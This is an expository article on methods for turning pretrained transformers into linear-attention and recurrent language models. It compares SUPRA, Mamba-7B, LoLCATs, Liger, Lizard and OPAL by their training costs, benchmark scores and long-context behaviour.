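Converting an existing transformer was not a new idea either. Kasai, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuning Pretrained Transformers into RNNs*, proposed a method called T2R: swap softmax attention for linear attention in a trained model, then continue training the whole model on ordinary text. They made the feature map learnable,

φ(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W and b are new parameters and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. T2R keeps the dividing sum and shrinks each head's 128-entry queries and keys to 32 entries, which makes the state smaller still.

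On a data set of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, converting the transformer took 98 GPU-hours, compared with 474 for training the same recurrent design from scratch. The converted model also had a lower perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next word, at 19.6 compared with 20.8 for the model trained from scratch. The original transformer's perplexity was 18.5.

SUPRA stands for Scalable UPtraining for Recurrent Attention, where uptraining means continuing to train a model after changing its architecture. SUPRA builds on T2R but changes several parts so that the method works on models with billions of parameters.

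SUPRA keeps T2R's learned ReLU map and uses the same W and b for queries and keys, so a query and a key that are identical before the map stay identical after it. ReLU also prevents negative features, and Kasai and colleagues had found that this makes training more stable. But the TRI team made W square, so the map turns a head's 128 entries into 128 features. This makes the state larger than T2R's, so it can hold more information about the text.

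SUPRA next adds rotary position encoding, which the first OpenLM models applied along the wrong dimension. Linear attention alone doesn't record where in the text each key came from, because S is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. SUPRA restores this information by applying the rotation to φ(q) and φ(k). Llama 2 and Mistral already used rotary encoding in their softmax attention.

The dividing sum had made earlier linear transformers unstable in training. When it is close to zero, the output and gradients can become very large, and rotation makes this more likely because it allows negative weights. SUPRA replaces the division with GroupNorm, which works like LayerNorm but normalizes each head's output separately. This keeps the output in a stable range. Sun and colleagues had used GroupNorm in the same place. They point out that multiplying a head's output by a constant doesn't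 change the result of GroupNorm, so removing the division loses little.

SUPRA also takes from their design a fixed decay γ for each head, a number slightly below 1. Before adding a new token, the head multiplies its state by γ, so older tokens gradually count for less and the state can't grow without limit. The decay rate differs between heads. With the default values in *Retentive Network*, a token's weight halves about every 22 tokens in the first head and about every 2,800 in the eighth.

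With Rᵢ for the rotation at position i, the complete formula is

outᵢ = GroupNorm( Σⱼ γ^(i−j) [Rᵢφ(qᵢ) · Rⱼφ(kⱼ)] vⱼ )

and the recurrent form is

Sᵢ = γSᵢ₋₁ + Rᵢφ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ, with outᵢ = GroupNorm( (Rᵢφ(qᵢ))ᵀSᵢ )

This looks a lot like Mamba's update, and Gu and Dao classify linear attention as a simple kind of state-space model. The main difference is that Mamba computes its rate of forgetting from each token, while γ is the same for every token, so a SUPRA head can't retain an important word for longer than an unimportant one. The TRI team suggested more flexible gates as a possible improvement.

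SUPRA trains the converted model only to predict the next token. Hedgehog, an earlier method from Stanford's Hazy Research group, instead trains linear attention to match the softmax weights. This requires comparing a weight for every pair of tokens, about four million pairs per head for a sequence of 2,048, and the TRI team thought it took too much computation for full training of large models. Hazy Research's *LoLCATs Blog Part 2* (2024) says that Hedgehog had converted Llama 2 7B for a single task, summarization, and credits TRI with showing that a converted 7B model could recover general language abilities.

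### The recipe and its cost

The team started from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B and trained on 20 billion or 100 billion further tokens of RefinedWeb. It used base models because instruction-tuned ones did not convert as well. The model it released, Mistral-SUPRA, had the longer training. These are its settings next to those of Mamba-7B:

| | Mamba-7B | Mistral-SUPRA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random parameters | Mistral 7B |
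| Layers | 64 | 32 |
| Training tokens | 1.2 trillion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per batch | 2 million | 2 million |
| Highest learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Final learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Warmup steps | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Time on 128 H100 GPUs | 3 weeks | 1.5 days |

The learning rate rises from near zero to its peak during warmup. The peak for converting Mistral 7B was a tenth of Mamba-7B's, presumably because larger steps would have erased more of what Mistral 7B had already learned.

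The team reported converting a 7B model at about 4,300 tokens per second per GPU, which works out to about 6,500 GPU-hours for 100 billion tokens and 1,300 for 20 billion. Toyota Research Institute's *Mistral-SUPRA* page lists 1.5 days on 128 GPUs for the released model, or only about 4,600 GPU-hours. The 6,500 and 4,600 GPU-hour totals are about 10% and 7% of the time spent on Mamba-7B. Neither includes the original training of Mistral 7B, which another company had paid for, so the saving is available only to those who can start from someone else's model.

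### What TRI released

TRI published the weights of both models under the Apache 2.0 license. Mamba-7B came first. The TRI account ivas-tri edited the model's page on April 16 (*Update README.md*, 2024), about a month before the SUPRA paper appeared.

The code for SUPRA is a modified copy of OpenLM. It adds a linear attention function that uses Lightning Attention 2, an existing fast GPU program. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code under an MIT license, with a creation date of April 15, 2024. When the site last checked, in March 2025, TRI's most recent change to the code was from May 23, 2024. Users need to install this copy to run Mistral-SUPRA, and can then switch between the parallel and recurrent forms with a single setting.

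## Testing the recurrent models, and what later work found

In its paper on SUPRA, *Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024), TRI compared its two models with transformers and with RWKV-5, an open recurrent model of similar size. It used six tests: HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which was run with five solved examples in each prompt.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | Average of all six | Average without MMLU |
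|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-7B | 1.2 trillion | 33.3 | 64.7 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-SUPRA | 20 billion after conversion | 28.0 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-SUPRA | 100 billion after conversion | 34.2 | 64.0 | 69.9 |
| RWKV-5 | 1.7 trillion | 34.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.9 | 65.4 | 69.4 |
| Mistral 7B | about 8 trillion (estimate) | 62.4 | 72.4 | 74.4 |

On average, Mamba-7B and the longer-trained Mistral-SUPRA score just below Llama 2 7B, and slightly above it when MMLU is excluded. Conversion preserved most of Mistral 7B's ability on the other five tests, but its MMLU score fell from 37 points above guessing to 9. Llama 2 7B's MMLU score fell to 24.9%, no better than guessing, after conversion with 20 billion tokens.

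TRI attributed the low scores to recurrent models' known weakness at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This explanation is doubtful for Mamba-7B, because OpenLM-7B, an ordinary transformer trained on about as much text, scored 34% on the same version of MMLU. Mamba-7B's 33.3% may simply reflect its training data. Mistral-SUPRA started from a model that did well, so its loss could have come from either the new architecture or the further training on 100 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, which TRI suspected was lower in quality than Mistral's own data. Training an unconverted Mistral 7B on the same text would have separated the two causes, but the paper has no such run.

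### What the 5% leaves out

According to the paper's abstract, SUPRA needs "5% of the training cost". The 100 billion tokens are indeed 5% of what Llama 2 7B was trained on, and about 8% of Mamba-7B's total. But like the GPU-hour totals for the conversion, the figure leaves out the original transformer's training. TRI's experiments with 1-billion-parameter models show how much depends on it:

| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
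|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens | 58.3 | 62.7 | 29.1 |
| SUPRA's design, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens | 54.7 | 59.6 | 27.8 |
| Transformer trained on 100 billion tokens, then converted with SUPRA | 51.7 | 57.5 | 27.4 |
| Transformer trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, not converted | 62.1 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| The same transformer, converted with SUPRA | 57.0 | 62.4 | 31.6 |
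| The same transformer, converted in two steps | 56.1 | 62.2 | 30.4 |
| The same transformer, converted with T2R | 40.6 | 53.8 | 27.9 |

Each conversion took 10 billion tokens, except the two-step one, which took 20 billion. A group that had to train its own transformer on 100 billion tokens would have gotten better results by training a linear model from the start. Even the conversion of the much stronger transformer only roughly matched a Mamba model trained from scratch on a sixteenth as much text. TRI therefore recommends starting from a strong pretrained model.

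### Longer texts

Recurrent models save the most memory on long texts, so TRI also tested its models on Qasper, which asks questions about research papers, and NarrativeQA, which asks about stories. It cut each text off at a set number of tokens. A model that makes good use of long texts should score higher when it gets more of the text. These are the NarrativeQA scores:

| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
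|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-7B | 19.70 | 0.28 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-SUPRA | 18.99 | 17.76 | 17.75 | 17.74 |
| RWKV-5 | 17.77 | 18.65 | 17.81 | 16.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.94 | 26.90 | 25.93 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B with rescaled positions | 21.32 | 22.61 | 23.0 | 14.27 |

Mamba-7B fails as soon as the text is longer than the 2,048-token sequences it was trained on, and its Qasper score drops from 19.68 to 5.58. It has enough memory to read 4,096 tokens, but it never learned to manage its state over that length.

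Mistral-SUPRA's scores barely change beyond 4,096 tokens, which looks like robustness but mostly comes from forgetting. TRI reports that even in the head with the slowest decay γ, a token's weight falls to 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ after 2,048 tokens. Solving γ²⁰⁴⁸ = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ gives γ ≈ 0.9961, and the weight halves every

ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.693 / 0.0039 ≈ 177 tokens.

About 2% of the weight is left after 1,000 tokens, and less than a millionth after 4,000. The start of a long story has therefore almost vanished from the state by the time the model reaches the question, and adding more of the story changes little. TRI compared this to attention through a window with soft edges.

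When TRI switched to the slower decay rates from *Retentive Network*, which let the model retain information from much earlier in the text, scores on short texts fell and scores on long texts didn't improve substantially. The decay explains why the scores are flat, but something else must also limit the model, perhaps the size of the state or the simple rule for updating it.

Transformers have trouble with long texts too. Llama 2 7B scored 0.0 at 8,192 tokens, twice its training length, but 23.0 after TRI applied YaRN, a method that rescales the rotary position encoding. The recurrent models still need less memory, but TRI acknowledged that such a simple fix largely cancels their advantage in quality beyond the training length.

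### Should linear attention imitate softmax?

TRI had two experimental reasons for replacing softmax attention instead of imitating it, besides the computation that imitation would take. The first was that T2R, the older conversion method, was unstable. It scored 40.6 on HellaSwag, compared with SUPRA's 57.0. A model with T2R's design reached 55.2 when trained from scratch, so the problem arose during conversion. TRI attributed it to the sum that T2R divides by when computing attention.

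The second was the two-step conversion, in which TRI first trained only the new parameters, to give them a chance to approximate softmax, and then trained the whole model. The resulting model scored 56.1 on HellaSwag, slightly worse than SUPRA despite twice the training. The paper doesn't specify which loss TRI used in the first step, so it is unclear how directly TRI trained the new layers to imitate the old ones.

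Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *LOLCATS*, came to the opposite conclusion. Their method, LoLCATs, has two stages:

1. **Attention transfer.** The original model stays frozen. At each layer, the program computes the output of softmax attention and the output of a new linear attention for the same input, and trains the new feature maps to reduce the squared difference. It passes the softmax output on to the next layer, so errors don't build up. Comparing outputs takes far less memory than comparing attention weights, as Hedgehog did.
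2. **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA).** The linear attention takes over, and the model trains on next-token prediction. The original weight matrices stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction to each attention matrix, made by multiplying two thin matrices.

The two stages used 40 million tokens in total, compared with SUPRA's 100 billion. Starting from Mistral 7B, LoLCATs averaged 70.7 on the same six tests, against 64.0 for SUPRA, and scored 51.4% on MMLU, against SUPRA's 34.2%. Zhang and colleagues also converted Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They report that the largest conversion took about 450 GPU-hours. TRI's reported training speed implies that SUPRA would take more than ten times as many for a 7B model.

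But LoLCATs differs from SUPRA in more than its training target. Each layer also keeps ordinary softmax attention for the latest 64 tokens and uses linear attention only for older ones. The training text consists of 50,000 instructions with answers, while SUPRA used raw web pages. Zhang and colleagues tested two of the changes separately on Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Average of six tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
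| Linear attention, next-token training only | 44.2 | 23.8 |
| With attention transfer | 55.3 | 23.8 |
| With the softmax window | 68.8 | 45.8 |
| With both | 70.7 | 52.8 |

Imitation clearly raised the average score, contrary to TRI's result, but it did not improve the MMLU score until the model also had a softmax window. A version of Mistral 7B with attention transfer but no window scored 28.2% on MMLU. Its average of 59.9 was below that of both versions of Mistral-SUPRA, though it had only a tiny fraction of their training.

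The amount of training may explain much of the disagreement. A model trained on 40 million tokens with most weights frozen depends heavily on a good starting point. TRI trained every weight on 10 billion tokens, so a better start probably mattered less. LoLCATs did need imitation at larger sizes. Its 405-billion-parameter model, using the window in both cases, scored 72.2% on MMLU with attention transfer and 33.9% without it.

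### How much work does the linear part do?

In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) tested the released LoLCATs version of Llama 3.1 8B with parts of its attention switched off. The full model averaged 71.1 on a set of short tests. It averaged 71.5 with only the softmax window and 34.0 with only the linear attention, the same as with no attention at all. Most of LoLCATs' performance on these tests therefore comes from its 64-token softmax window. MMLU was a partial exception, since removing the linear attention lowered the score by about three points.

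The cause seems to be the training target. LoLCATs trains window attention and linear attention together to match the softmax output, and the window attention matches it well enough to leave the linear attention little to learn. When Benfeghoul and colleagues trained linear attention alone to match softmax, it learned something useful. They also found that ReLU, which T2R and SUPRA use in their feature maps, worked poorly for this. After a short round of imitation on a Mistral model, the average score was 36.1 with ReLU and 46.9 with a softmax feature map, compared with 34.4 for no attention. TRI may therefore have tested imitation with an unsuitable function.

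The next two methods kept the window and added gates that depend on the text, as TRI had suggested for SUPRA. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Liger*, computed the gates from the existing keys, with no new parameters, and skipped the imitation stage. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lizard*, used a small learned gate, a 128-token window and an imitation stage. Their paper appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The table shows the methods applied to Mistral 7B:

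| Method | Training tokens | MMLU | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPRA | 100 billion | 34.2 | 64.0 |
| LoLCATs, as first reported | 40 million | 51.4 | 70.7 |
| LoLCATs, in the *Liger* paper | 40 million | 23.7 | 59.8 |
| Liger | 20 million | 36.3 | 65.1 |
| Lizard | 40 million | 60.8 | 72.2 |
| Mistral 7B, not converted | – | 62.4 | 72.4 |

SUPRA comes last or nearly last, depending on which figures for LoLCATs are right. The two sets of LoLCATs figures differ by almost 28 points on MMLU, so small gaps between these methods are weak evidence that one is better. Liger beats SUPRA by only about one point on average, and it also relies on its window. When Lan and colleagues removed the recurrent part in a test on Llama 3 8B, the average fell from 67.6 to 66.2. Removing the window lowered it to 54.2.

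Lizard makes better use of its recurrent part. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 61.2% on MMLU, compared with 42.2% without the gated module and 39.7% without the window. Doubling the window to 256 tokens also lowered the score, to 44.6%, and Nguyen and colleagues think a large window stops the recurrent part from learning. After training to find passkeys hidden in 2,048 tokens of text, Lizard could retrieve them from texts of up to 8,192 tokens, while LoLCATs failed beyond its training length. This is better evidence of long memory than a high MMLU score, although both models were trained on this exact task.

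Work from 2026 mostly follows the imitation approach. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) first trains linear attention to approximate softmax, using Hedgehog's procedure, and then converts the result into a Mamba model. *Priming* (2026) credits SUPRA with showing that a converted transformer can stay competitive on standard tests, but notes that the conversion took about 100 billion tokens. By then, another method could produce a purely recurrent model with 350 to 700 million tokens.

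### After Mamba-7B

Mamba-7B soon had a much stronger successor. In October 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute, which had also made RefinedWeb, described a pure Mamba model with the same number of layers and the same vector size. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024), in *Falcon Mamba*, trained it on 5.8 trillion tokens, almost five times as many as TRI had used, and tested TRI's model alongside it:

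| Test | Mamba-7B | Falcon Mamba 7B before the last stage | Falcon Mamba 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 80.9 | 80.3 | 80.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.3 | 49.2 | 62.0 |
| MMLU | 33.4 | 57.3 | 62.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.7 | 21.8 | 52.5 |

These scores are not comparable with TRI's because the prompts contained different numbers of examples. The two models score about the same on HellaSwag but very differently on knowledge and mathematics. Since they have nearly the same architecture, the architecture can't explain Mamba-7B's low MMLU score. Falcon Mamba's training text included books, scientific papers, code and mathematics as well as web pages. The last stage of training, about a tenth of the total, added educational pages, synthetic text and a small share of instruction data. Zuo and colleagues concluded that data and training methods matter more than architecture.

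That conclusion fits tests with short prompts, but it may not apply to finding one detail in a long text. Many developers therefore moved to hybrids, in which most layers are recurrent and a few keep full attention, so that the model can still look up an earlier token exactly. Zamba-7B, a hybrid trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 57.7% on MMLU in the comparison by Lan and colleagues, and its successor Zamba2-7B scored 64.8% after 2.1 trillion. Attention layers don't guarantee a good result, since another hybrid, StripedHyena-Nous-7B, scored 26.0%.

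Hybrids have a clearer advantage on long texts. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested converted models on finding facts hidden in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of text. QRWKV6-7B, which has no full attention left, found 0.1% of them, while the transformer it was converted from found them all. The fully recurrent Llamba models also scored below 1%, but Zebra-Llama-8B, a hybrid, found 68%. The paper did not test SUPRA, but it would probably have done as badly as the other fully recurrent models because of its fast decay.

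Their own method, OPAL, keeps full attention in every fourth layer and uses Gated DeltaNet in the rest. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that can overwrite individual entries in its state, whereas SUPRA can only add new entries and let all of them fade. OPAL first trains the new layers to imitate the old ones, then trains the whole model to match the original's predictions on existing text. In the last stage, the converted model generates text and the original transformer scores every token. This matters because a small error in the state affects all later tokens, and a model trained only on existing text never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

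After training on 3 billion tokens, OPAL's version of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, found all the hidden facts. It scored 92.0% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, compared with 96.4% for the original. On the harder problems of the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, it scored 40.4%, compared with 63.7%. It also kept only 87% of the original's performance on short common-sense tests, the kind on which SUPRA had done best. At 128,000 tokens of context, it needed about a quarter of the original's memory and generated text about twice as fast. Its remaining attention layers still need a cache, so a fully recurrent model would save more memory.

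By 2026, major open-weight models were using hybrid designs, including the Qwen3.5 family, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, according to Raje and colleagues. Work on pure Mamba models, which have no attention layers, continues at a smaller scale. State-spaces' *Mamba-3 MIMO 895M* has 895 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Mamba-3 layers also work in hybrids. When Raje and colleagues used them instead of Gated DeltaNet in a hybrid version of Qwen3-4B, the model scored 91.0% on MATH-500 after training on 1 billion tokens of its own text.
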